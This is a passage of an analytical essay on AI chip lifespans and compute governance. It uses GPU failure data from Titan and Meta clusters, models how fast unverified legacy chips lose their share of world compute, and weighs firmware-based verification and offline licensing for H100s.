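*Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, a 2024 article by Shilov on the technology news site Tom's Hardware, spread an engineer's claim about GPUs at cloud providers, which are busy 60 to 70 percent of the time. The engineer said these GPUs would typically survive one or two years, and three at most. Shilov took the claim from a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, which quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity.

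In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Goedecke looked for the interview the quote came from. Some of Tech Fund's similar posts credited Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions, so this quote may also have come from Tegus. Goedecke suspects that such interviews reward people for sounding confident, and notes that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate could have stated it. The point about motives is speculative, but the quoted claim has no data behind it.

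Shilov tried to support the three-year maximum with figures from Meta, which had trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and their memory caused 72. If each of these 220 interruptions had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its GPUs a year. (Shilov's article also gives the 148 as 30.1 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions, but 148 is 35 percent of 419, so either the count or the percentage is wrong.) Even at 9 percent a year, three quarters of the GPUs would still work after three years and about half after seven. Shilov adds that failures may become more common after the first year, but the rate would have to rise far above 9 percent for three years to be the maximum.

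### Titan and Summit

Much better evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from late 2012 to August 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), by Ostrouchov and colleagues, analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. The data identify each GPU by serial number and record where it sat, how long it served, and whether and how it failed. A failure was either a lost connection to the server's main processor or a double-bit error in the GPU's memory, which the hardware could detect but not correct.

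Many GPUs left Titan while they still worked, so a simple count of failures would be misleading. Ostrouchov and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method that counts each GPU only while it is under observation. Suppose one of 100 GPUs fails in the first year and the laboratory then removes 49 working ones. If one of the remaining 50 fails in the second year, estimated survival over two years is 0.99 × 0.98, or 97 percent. The method assumes that the removed GPUs would have failed at the same rate as those that stayed. If the laboratory mostly removed GPUs that it expected to fail, the estimate is too high.

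Each Titan cabinet held three cages of GPUs, stacked vertically. Goedecke reads the published curves as showing that over 95 percent of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. At six years, survival in that cage was above 90 percent for the lower positions and above 60 percent for the highest ones.

These figures make the GPUs look somewhat more durable than they were overall, because the bottom cage was the coolest. The cooling unit was at the bottom of each cabinet, and temperatures rose toward the top (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*). GPUs in the two lower cages tended to last longer than those in the top one, with a bigger difference for lost connections than for memory errors (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023, *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*).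 A reanalysis of the data with a neural network also found the highest risk in the top cage (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026, *SSH-Net*). Goedecke reasonably chose the bottom cage to separate the life of the GPU from the effects of poor cooling, but data centers in practice have warm spots too.

Min, Hong and colleagues studied the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 1,127 lost their connection and 3,093 had double-bit errors. The other 15,099, or 78 percent, had not failed when last observed, but some of them had left the machine early, so 78 percent is not a six-year survival rate.

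In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues trace most of the GPU failures between late 2015 and early 2017 to a resistor of the wrong type. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit permanently. This could happen to an idle GPU as long as the power was on, so heavy use had little to do with these failures. Min, Hong and colleagues note that only a few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onward failed, although these GPUs had at most three and a half years in which to fail.

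Oak Ridge decided to replace about half of Titan's GPUs after the failures began, according to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan*. Over the machine's life, more than 30,000 GPUs served in its 18,688 positions. Titan is good evidence that many individual GPUs can last six years, but the whole machine lasted that long only because Oak Ridge could get thousands of replacements.

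The Titan supercomputer was still working when Oak Ridge closed it to put money and staff into the newer Summit, so its economic life ended before its physical life did. It had ranked 12th among the world's fastest supercomputers that June, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019).

Summit ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had bought a second set of GPUs for it. That is consistent with most of them physically lasting at least six years, but without failure records it is weaker evidence than Titan's. Both machines also used older chips. An H100 draws around 700 watts, more than those chips did, and the extra heat could shorten its life, particularly where cooling is poor.

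### Why an interrupted job is not a dead chip

Failure figures for newer GPUs mostly come from AI companies, which care about interruptions to training. In a typical large run, all the chips work in step, so a fault in one stops the rest. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, usually without the faulty server. The more chips a job uses, the more often this happens, even if each chip is very reliable.

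*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports failures over 11 months on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one had 2.34. Each server held eight GPUs, so if every failure had destroyed one GPU, the larger cluster would have lost 30 percent of its GPUs a year.

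Most of the failures that Kokolis and colleagues counted did not end a GPU's working life. Their count includes transient faults, such as a memory error or a network link that briefly drops out, as well as permanent faults that need repair or replacement. It also includes problems in the network and file storage. A software bug caused one wave of GPU timeouts, and a driver patch fixed it. The researchers also searched for servers that kept failing and found 40, less than 2 percent of either cluster. GPUs were the root cause in 28 percent of the cases they classified, and the rest involved parts such as ordinary memory, network cards and power supplies.

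Meta's Llama 3 run looks similar. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned, for example to upgrade firmware. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78 percent had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, and 58.7 percent (about 246) involved GPUs. That is roughly one GPU-related interruption per GPU every ten years. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

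A single bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which engineers traced 37 interruptions of one kind to seven servers. Counting each interruption as a dead server would have overstated the number of servers lost fivefold. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, had fallen to 7.4 percent of interruptions, partly because Meta was isolating faulty GPUs faster.

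These figures do not support a three-year limit, but they also do not include a six-year survival rate for the A100 or H100. The H100 has not been on sale long enough for anyone to have complete six-year data.

### Prices, schedules and retirements

Owners' decisions are the best evidence of how long accelerators stay worth running. In February 2026, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of those servers could have been more than five years old. However, technicians may have replaced GPUs inside them, and Goedecke raises the possibility that AWS was drawing on a reserve of unused A100s. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, cites a note in which the research firm Alpine Macro says Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization.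 Cloud companies benefit when investors believe their hardware lasts, but both claims are fairly specific.

Depreciation schedules are less informative. SiliconANGLE notes that the big cloud companies adopted six-year schedules before they did most of their AI spending, so the change reflected experience with general-purpose servers. Among companies that specialize in AI computing, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. SiliconANGLE expects the large companies to settle on five. It expects GPUs to be used for training in their first two years, for answering users' requests in the next two and for less urgent work after that.

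The investor Michael Burry thinks the depreciation schedules are far too long, and estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If he is right, their profits are overstated, but the chips could still run for just as long.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by Mihir Kshirsagar, makes a more detailed case against long schedules. Nvidia argues that older training chips find new buyers who use them for other work. Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough such buyers, given that Nvidia's data-center sales exceed $115 billion a year and better chips arrive every 12 to 18 months. A used H100 also needs power, cooling and networking, so the companies able to buy old chips are largely the ones trying to sell them. Rental prices seemed to support his doubts. An H100 once rented for more than $8 an hour, but by mid-December 2025 it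 rented for $2.10, and an A100 for $1.35.

Rents then rose. Digital Citizen reports that an H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 later in the year, and that the newer B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. A100 rents reportedly increased too. Digital Citizen does not name the market report behind these numbers, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact prices. A temporary shortage could also explain the rise, in which case it would be weak evidence of what an H100 will earn in its sixth year.

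Kshirsagar also writes that rents had fallen to operating costs plus a small margin. This seems too pessimistic if electricity is the main cost. Each H100's share of a DGX server's maximum power is about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling, staff and the building add to that, but an owner who has already paid for the chip would probably still make money renting it out at $2 an hour.

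Kshirsagar asks whether resale values justify five- or six-year depreciation schedules, and accepts that old chips will find buyers at some price. Low prices are bad for a cloud company's investors, but they make it easier for someone to build up an unmonitored stock of chips.

### Three owners with the same chips

How long an accelerator stays worth running depends on which resources its owner is short of, so an A100 could be worth replacing in one data center and keeping in another.

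A firm that cannot get more electricity has good reason to replace its A100s early with newer Blackwell chips, if it can afford them. Goedecke cites figures that a Blackwell B100 draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. A site with enough power for 10,000 A100s could then run 5,000 B100s, which would do the work of 25,000 A100s. Kshirsagar cites an index that puts Blackwell's efficiency advantage far higher, at around 25 times, though probably for a different kind of work. The replaced A100s still work, however, and may go to an owner with power to spare.

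A firm with plenty of electricity but too few chips would run its old A100s alongside new B100s, because the two would not be competing for power. It would keep each A100 until the chip earned less than it cost to run, or until repairs became too expensive. Better software can postpone that point. Alpine Macro estimates that software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch.

A state that cannot buy new chips would keep its old ones longest. It would have no better chip to put in the same rack, so it would lack the first firm's reason for replacing its A100s. It may also accept running costs that no company would, if it wants the chips for a military or strategic project. The chips would then stay worth running almost until they fail. China is the closest real example, although it makes its own accelerators and still obtains some foreign ones. Alpine Macro describes China's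 demand for chips as "insatiable" and its supply as several generations behind that of the United States.

Such a state would need spares from the start. Suppose it wanted 150,000 working H100s after six years, enough for the large training run described earlier. If 90 percent survived, as in the best positions in Titan's bottom cage, it would need to start with about 167,000. If only 60 percent survived, it would need 250,000. It should also store the spares unpowered, since a defect like the one in Titan's resistors could ruin GPUs that were powered but idle. A defect that affected a whole generation would be the worst case, because the state could not order thousands of replacements as Oak Ridge did.

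Ordinary operation takes fewer spares, but it relies on broken machines being repaired. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on a language model project that used 60 servers and kept four spares. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware fails at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many failures need repair by the vendor. If those rates applied to whole servers and nobody repaired them, only 16 to 48 percent would still work after three years.

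A competent state would do better than that, because its technicians could combine parts from broken servers. Meta's experience suggests that many persistent faults are in components that are easier to obtain than GPUs. Losing Nvidia's software support would hurt more gradually. The state could keep using a driver version that worked, but it would have to diagnose new faults itself and go without later fixes.

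A state could also adapt its work to unreliable hardware. Some of Titan's users reserved one or two extra nodes so that a job could restart if a GPU failed, and others ran smaller jobs. In July 2017, Oak Ridge began steering its largest jobs toward the more reliable GPUs. In simulations, this gave those jobs 33 percent more time on the more reliable GPUs. Methods like these would let a state keep training on an aging cluster, though more slowly and with fewer chips each year.

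The owner with the strongest reason to hide old chips may also keep them longest. A verifier who relied on how often American cloud companies replace their chips would probably underestimate how long hidden ones stay in use. Six years seems a safer planning assumption than three for well-cooled chips with a supply of spares, and some would last longer.

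## Whether hardware turnover makes the old stock unimportant

Even if hidden chips can run for six years or more, they might stop mattering sooner because of turnover. Some old chips fail or go out of service, while factories add so many new ones that the old stock soon supplies only a small part of the world's computing power. If that part is small enough not to matter, an agreement could require verification only in new chips and wait for the old stock's share to shrink.

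*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the clearest case that governance can work without covering every chip, as long as it covers new computing power as it comes into use. Gomes accepts that chips without attestation will keep running for years, leaving a significant fraction of computing power ungoverned during the transition. Gomes cites as precedents the phaseout of leaded gasoline and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that eliminated ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Both set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years.

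The comparison with old refrigerators is only partly convincing. Each old refrigerator leaks a little CFC, so the harm is roughly proportional to the number still around. If the worry is a single forbidden training run, the harm from old chips isn't proportional in this way, because the run becomes possible only once there are enough of them to carry it out, however many verified chips exist elsewhere.

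### How fast the old share falls

Suppose that every chip sold after some cut-off date is verifiable, and that nobody retrofits the earlier ones. Let S be the total stock on that date, and suppose the total grows by a factor of g each year. If nobody retires any chips, the total after n years is S × g^n. S of that is still legacy stock, so the legacy share is g^-n.

At g = 2.5, the share falls to 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6.4 percent after three. At g = 1.3, it is still 46 percent after three years and takes more than ten years to fall to 6.4 percent.

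Retirement makes the legacy share fall faster. If a fraction s of the legacy chips survives each year, the share after n years becomes (s/g)^n, where g is now the growth of the working stock after retirements. The 90 percent annual survival rate in the table is an assumption. It would leave 53 percent of the legacy chips working after six years, which is pessimistic for well-cooled chips, judging by the Titan supercomputer.

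| Years after cut-off | g = 2.5, no retirement | g = 2.5, 90% survive each year | g = 1.3, no retirement | g = 1.3, 90% survive each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 77% | 69% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 59% | 48% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4.7% | 46% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 27% | 16% |

At the higher growth rate, old chips become a smaller share of the total almost entirely because of new sales, and how long they last makes little difference. The turnover argument therefore depends much more on future sales than on failure rates.

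The figure of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and is the annual growth of the computing power sold each quarter, whereas g is the growth of the whole stock. The two are equal only after sales have grown at a steady rate for several years. If a new industry sells 1 unit of computing power in its first year, then 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6, its stock goes from 1 to 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. The stock therefore grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. AI chips seem to be following a similar path. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put the growth of total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, when newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold, and its November 2026 figure for annual capacity growth was 2.6-fold. For now, 2.5 is a reasonable approximation of g, though perhaps slightly low.

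That growth rate could soon be too high. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Spending is a more basic limit on growth. Epoch AI expects annual investment in AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and warns that rapid growth is not guaranteed after that.

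A slowdown in sales would quickly weaken dilution. After years of steady 2.5-fold annual growth, the most recent year's sales make up 60 percent of the stock. If the computing power sold each year then stayed flat, the stock would grow to 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8 times its size at the cut-off over the next three years. The legacy share would then be 36 percent, compared with 6.4 percent if growth had continued. The stock would grow by a factor of about 1.27 in the third year, so g = 1.3 is not an extreme assumption. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power each year. At that rate, if spending stayed flat, the legacy share would be about 19 percent after three years.

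### Old chips with new software

The legacy chips' share of total computing power can fall sharply while most of their computing power remains in use. Suppose the cut-off were today, when the stock is roughly 50 million H100-equivalents. If the total grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach about 780 million after three years. If 90 percent of the legacy chips survived each year, about 36 million H100-equivalents of them would remain, which is about 5 percent of the new total and 73 percent of the original stock.

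In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett objects that a large enough absolute quantity of untracked chips may undermine an agreement even if most of the world's computing power is easy to track. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to keep the option of halting advanced AI development.

The legacy chips can also do more each year, because training methods and data keep improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

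Suppose an owner hides 100,000 H100s at the cut-off and 90 percent survive each year. After three years, 72,900 still work. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, it will be 1,000 times as efficient by then, and the remaining chips could train a model that would have taken 72.9 million H100s with the methods available at the cut-off.

| Efficiency gain per year | Working H100s after three years | Equivalent number of H100s using cut-off-date methods |
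|---|---|---|
| None | 72,900 | 72,900 |
| 2× | 72,900 | 580,000 |
| 3× | 72,900 | 2.0 million |
| 10× | 72,900 | 73 million |

Each year, the effective computing power of the hidden stock is multiplied by the share of chips that survive and by the factor by which software efficiency improves. If 90 percent of chips survive, effective power shrinks only if software efficiency improves by less than about 11 percent a year. Every central estimate discussed here is far above that.

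The rate is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based on how quickly the computation needed by the most efficient models at each capability level fell, but its result depends on subjective weights for the different levels. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) holds the training budget fixed and estimates that capability improves by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale. These differences become enormous when compounded over several years, so the 73 million in the table shows what a tenfold rate would imply and is not a forecast.

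An owner with a fixed stock may also gain less than these estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress therefore came from developers using more computing power each year, which the owner of a fixed stock cannot do.

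With this taken into account, the paper's results imply a gain of about 2.23-fold a year for runs of around 10^23 operations. At that rate, the 72,900 surviving chips would be equivalent to about 810,000, still eight times the original stock. But the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 operations. It also does not measure gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. Data could help a hidden project a great deal. For example, distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, let developers keep 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of its training computation.

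A hidden project can benefit from better methods only if it learns of them or develops them itself. Companies publish some of their methods, and an agreement might restrict further research. Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need such restrictions, but expects they would be hard to verify.

### The cost of a year's delay

The share model gives the same percentages whether the cut-off comes in 2027 or 2029. At g = 2.5, the legacy share would be 6.4 percent three years after either cut-off. But the later cut-off would leave far more old computing power in the world, because each further year of unverified sales multiplies the legacy stock by 2.5. A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would grow to 125 million after one year and about 310 million after two.

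If a government put off the requirement for one year, chip failures would take almost nine years to shrink the stock back to its earlier size. This assumes that the stock grows 2.5-fold during the delay and that 90 percent of chips survive each year afterwards.

Some delay may be unavoidable. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification approaches they examined would need years of research and development. If two more years passed before suitable chips were ready, the eventual legacy stock would be 6.25 times as large as it is now. A weaker mechanism that could ship sooner might therefore be worth having, even if its replacement were already in development. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect, so announcing a cut-off well in advance could increase sales of chips without verification features.

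The number of chips that someone could hide may grow more slowly than the total, since the largest cloud companies buy most new chips and are easy to find. Still, Barnett points out that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A delay would also give smugglers more time to buy chips that nobody can track.

### Four agreements

The effect of turnover depends on whether the agreement's cap rises or stays fixed. One way to compare the two is to start with the 79,000 H100s that could reach 10^27 operations in a year.

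Turnover helps most with a cap that rises with the most advanced models. Epoch AI finds that leading training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a cap of 10^27 operations rose at that rate, it would reach 1.25 × 10^29 after three years. Breaking it within a year would then take about 9.9 million H100s, more than a quarter of the 36 million H100-equivalents of legacy stock left worldwide in the earlier example. After five years, a violation would need more old computing power than existed at the cut-off. Better software would not help the cheater, because the cap is measured in operations and compliant developers would have better software too.

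This protection weakens if training compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI expects leading developers to eventually use so much of the world's computing power that their growth has to slow toward the growth rate of the total supply. If the cap rose only 2.5-fold a year, an owner would need about 1.2 million H100s after three years. If it rose 1.3-fold a year, about 174,000 would be enough. Hiding 174,000 would still be hard, but much easier than hiding 9.9 million.

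If a cap on training is fixed, old chips don't become less useful for exceeding it as their share of the total stock shrinks. An owner who needs 79,000 H100s to reach the cap at the cut-off still needs 79,000 three years later, however many Blackwell chips other people have bought. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap training, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest cap and would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A run of 10^24 operations takes 79 H100s for a year, so five groups of the permitted size would be enough if they could work together efficiently.

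A fixed cap also permits more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their cap to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect, which is partly why they would restrict research. If states kept lowering the cap instead, a cheater would need fewer chips each year. If methods improved tenfold a year, the number needed would fall from 79,000 H100s to 7,900 after one year. If they improved threefold a year, that drop would take about two years. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if the owner does not try to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. So the old stock could become more dangerous under a falling cap even as its share of the world's computing power shrank.

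A state cut off from new chips keeps its old ones, and new chips in other countries do not reduce what the old ones can do. Suppose the state holds a tenth of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents at the cut-off. After three years, it has less than half a percent of the world's computing power, which would matter in a commercial or military competition that depended on relative computing power. But it would still have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, all unverified, which is 46 times what it needs for a run of 10^27 operations within a year.

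China is only partly in this position, since it makes its own accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the United States. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 105,000. Horinger could still complete a run of 10^27 operations in about nine months if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. New Chinese chips would reduce the legacy share in China only if the Chinese government also required verification in them.

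If an agreement halts chip production, new chips no longer dilute the legacy stock, which can then shrink only as chips are retired. If production stops before any verifiable chips have been sold, legacy chips remain 100 percent of the stock, however many fail. If some verifiable chips are already in use and fail at the same rate as legacy chips, the legacy share stays where it was when production stopped.

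Halting production of advanced AI chips seems technically feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only a handful of factories and suppliers can make them, and treat stopping production as a last resort if tracking fails. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to check that factories have closed. A halt would keep the legacy stock from growing, which is better than another year of unverified sales. But if 90 percent of chips survive each year, half of the old ones would still work after six and a half years. Owners would also have more reason to repair them, because they could not buy replacements.

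Anyone who wants strict limits cannot also rely on turnover to take care of old chips. A halt would stop new chips from diluting the old stock, and a fixed or falling cap would make that dilution irrelevant. Under any of these rules, states would have to find the old chips and then retrofit, monitor or retire them.

### Whether the new chips will be verified

The share model also assumes that new chips will have working verification features and that owners and verifiers will use them. If either assumption fails, turnover replaces old unverified chips with faster unverified ones.

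Suppose verification works and is in use for a fraction v of the computing power added after the cut-off. With no retirements, the unverified stock after n years is S × [1 + (1 − v)(g^n − 1)]. If v is 80 percent and g is 2.5, the unverified share after three years is 25 percent, compared with 6.4 percent under full coverage, and it eventually levels off at 20 percent. Reaching 80 percent coverage would be a considerable achievement, but the unverified stock would still almost quadruple over those three years, from 50 million H100-equivalents to about 196 million.

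Verification technology is not yet good enough to take for granted. Ansari classifies 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Baker and colleagues think that determined states could probably circumvent both on-chip features and external devices until research and infrastructure improve substantially. If someone defeated the verification three years after the cut-off and nobody could repair it, every chip sold in those years would join the legacy stock, just as if the cut-off had been delayed by three years.

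Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering, because Nvidia and other manufacturers may wait for a legal requirement. That requirement would have to cover use as well as installation. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they prove their location, since a feature that an owner can switch off cannot show that a chip is in an authorized place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also recommends that inspectors check whether new chips contain verification mechanisms built to specification.

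However, turnover could make the old stock unimportant without every part of this technology. If inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, they know where it is even if its security features are poor. They can then use cameras and outside measurements, and cut the power if they cannot resolve a suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient to control known chips, although they do not assess the legal and political obstacles. Barnett also expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding old ones. It is therefore more plausible that inspectors could verify which new chips exist and where they are than what those chips compute.

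### Relative and absolute power

Old chips may matter less over time even if new software makes them more useful, because that software also runs on the verified chips. In the example with 90 percent survival, the verified chips would have about 20 times the computing power of the legacy stock after three years. If states mainly want time to prepare defenses against new capabilities, a hidden project that falls further behind each year may be tolerable, because defenders could use more advanced models than the project could train, and far more copies of them.

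New chips are also better suited to running models than the share model suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that growth continued, legacy chips would provide only about 1 percent of this capacity after three years, even if none were retired. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once every new chip goes to a monitored site, verifiers have to search for hidden stock only when states join the agreement. A search can make progress even if it takes years, because nobody can replace the chips it finds.

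The opposing argument is that some models would be dangerous in anyone's hands. If a model could cause a catastrophe, or help to build one that could, it would matter little that the chips used to train it were only 5 percent of the world's stock. Barnett argues that a hidden project would need to succeed only once. A cluster of a few GPUs could then run the model. No one yet knows how to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted, and deletion would not remove the knowledge that it can be built.

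The second argument seems stronger for agreements meant to prevent a particular capability, while turnover works well for agreements meant to keep the most advanced work under observation. But turnover takes time, and on the day a rising cap of 10^27 operations took effect, new chips would not yet have diluted the old stock. An owner would need only 79,000 H100s to reach the cap, out of a stock equivalent to 50 million. A verifier would need another way to check old chips for at least the first few years.

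## Adding verification by firmware update

A firmware update is potentially the fastest way to bring old chips under verification, because it needs no new parts and one release could serve millions of chips. Owners already install updates to fix bugs and security holes. A verification feature would reach their servers the same way, and owners would control the last step, which is installing it.

### From Nvidia's build to the owner's restart

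Nvidia writes the firmware for its data-center GPUs and signs the packages that contain it. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* describes a 2026 release with separate files for the motherboard, other components and the tray that holds the GPUs. The file for the GPU tray includes a new VBIOS, the start-up firmware on the GPU's board. The server checks the package before installing it. According to Nvidia's *Security*, a feature named Secure Flash blocks unsigned firmware images.

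Owners of Nvidia's own DGX servers download firmware packages from Nvidia's support portal. Other manufacturers that build servers around the H100 distribute the firmware themselves. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last updated in September 2026, directs H100 owners to Dell's website. HPE supplies its own installation tool, but the owner who started the forum thread *Nvidia H100 PCIe VBIOS update* (2024) could not get it to run. Supermicro tells owners whose H100 firmware is very old to install an intermediate version first, and to ask its technical support for the file. A verification update would probably need these companies' help as well as Nvidia's.

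The update then depends on the owner to install the package. According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, an administrator needs the network address, user name and password of the server's management computer. Updating the GPU tray takes about 12 minutes, and the new firmware takes effect after a full restart. For some components, the administrator has to cut all power to the server. These steps are not a great burden, and Meta's Llama 3 training run included planned pauses for firmware upgrades.

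When the power returns, the GPU checks the new firmware's signatures, as it does at every start. The A100 also verifies its firmware, but the process is longer and the driver must coordinate several stages, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

Even owners who want an update can find it hard to get. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user trying to turn on confidential computing needed VBIOS version 96.00.68, but the card had 96.00.30. Another group had the same problem and eventually got the new version from their hardware vendor. A reply confirmed that owners should arrange all such updates through their vendors.

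The minimum has also risen over time. Nvidia listed version 96.00.5E as the minimum for the early-access release of confidential computing (the numbers are hexadecimal, so 5E comes before 68). By August 2025, the minimum for the H100 was 96.00.D9, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025). The first firmware package for the DGX H100 contained 96.00.61, according to Nvidia's *Version 1.0.0*. The firmware on a server still running that package would be too old for current confidential computing, so some dormant chips need new firmware before anyone can switch on their security features.

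### What new firmware can and cannot add

A firmware update can add any function the existing circuits can perform. Nvidia has already added measurements to servers after selling them. Its change log for the DGX H100's management computer lists finer readings of GPU energy use in one release and better energy counters in a later one. Those readings go to the owner, so a verifier would need a version of them that the owner could not alter.

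Usage metering could work in a similar way. New firmware could add up the readings from the chip's existing counters and sign the totals.

Enabling chips to reply to location queries may be even easier. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie, a compute security specialist and former Intel firmware engineer, says that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update and that this would not be much work. Firmware that shut a chip down in a forbidden country would be harder to secure and, according to AI Frontiers, might require more extensive changes.

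*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes both functions, along with licenses and regular checks that nobody has tampered with the chip. It says these measures would supplement export controls by reducing the expected number of working smuggled chips, though their security would not be perfect. Imperfect security is better suited to enforcing export controls than to enforcing a ban on small training runs.

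A firmware update cannot add a circuit or a tamper-resistant case, so the new firmware would be no better protected against physical attack than the security hardware it depends on.

An update also cannot add a factory-installed key like the one Nvidia burns into each H100. New firmware might be able to make an A100 generate a key, but Nvidia would have no factory record of it, so a remote verifier could not tell whether the key belonged to a real A100 or to a program imitating one. An inspector at the server could register the key, but it would probably be less well protected than one in an H100's fuses.

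### A license that runs out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) is the most developed proposal for a firmware retrofit. It describes a simple version of offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission to run. The idea of offline licensing comes from earlier reports by CNAS and RAND.

A license is a small file containing the ID of one chip, the license's own ID and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Clock cycles are the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret key. Petrie's example permits 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's top speed.

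Each time the chip starts, it first completes its normal firmware checks. It then looks for a stored license and checks that:

1. the chip ID in the license matches its own;
2. the license ID is higher than that of any license it has used before;
3. the allowance is a sensible number, for instance not a negative one;
4. the signature matches the regulator's public key.

That public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who replaced it would invalidate Nvidia's signature. If a license passes, the chip records its ID as used, adds the permitted cycles to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and does not resume computing.

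Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to write rules about. The chips don't need an internet connection, because an owner can collect their IDs, email them to the regulator and carry the licenses back to the site.

### What the design assumes about the H100

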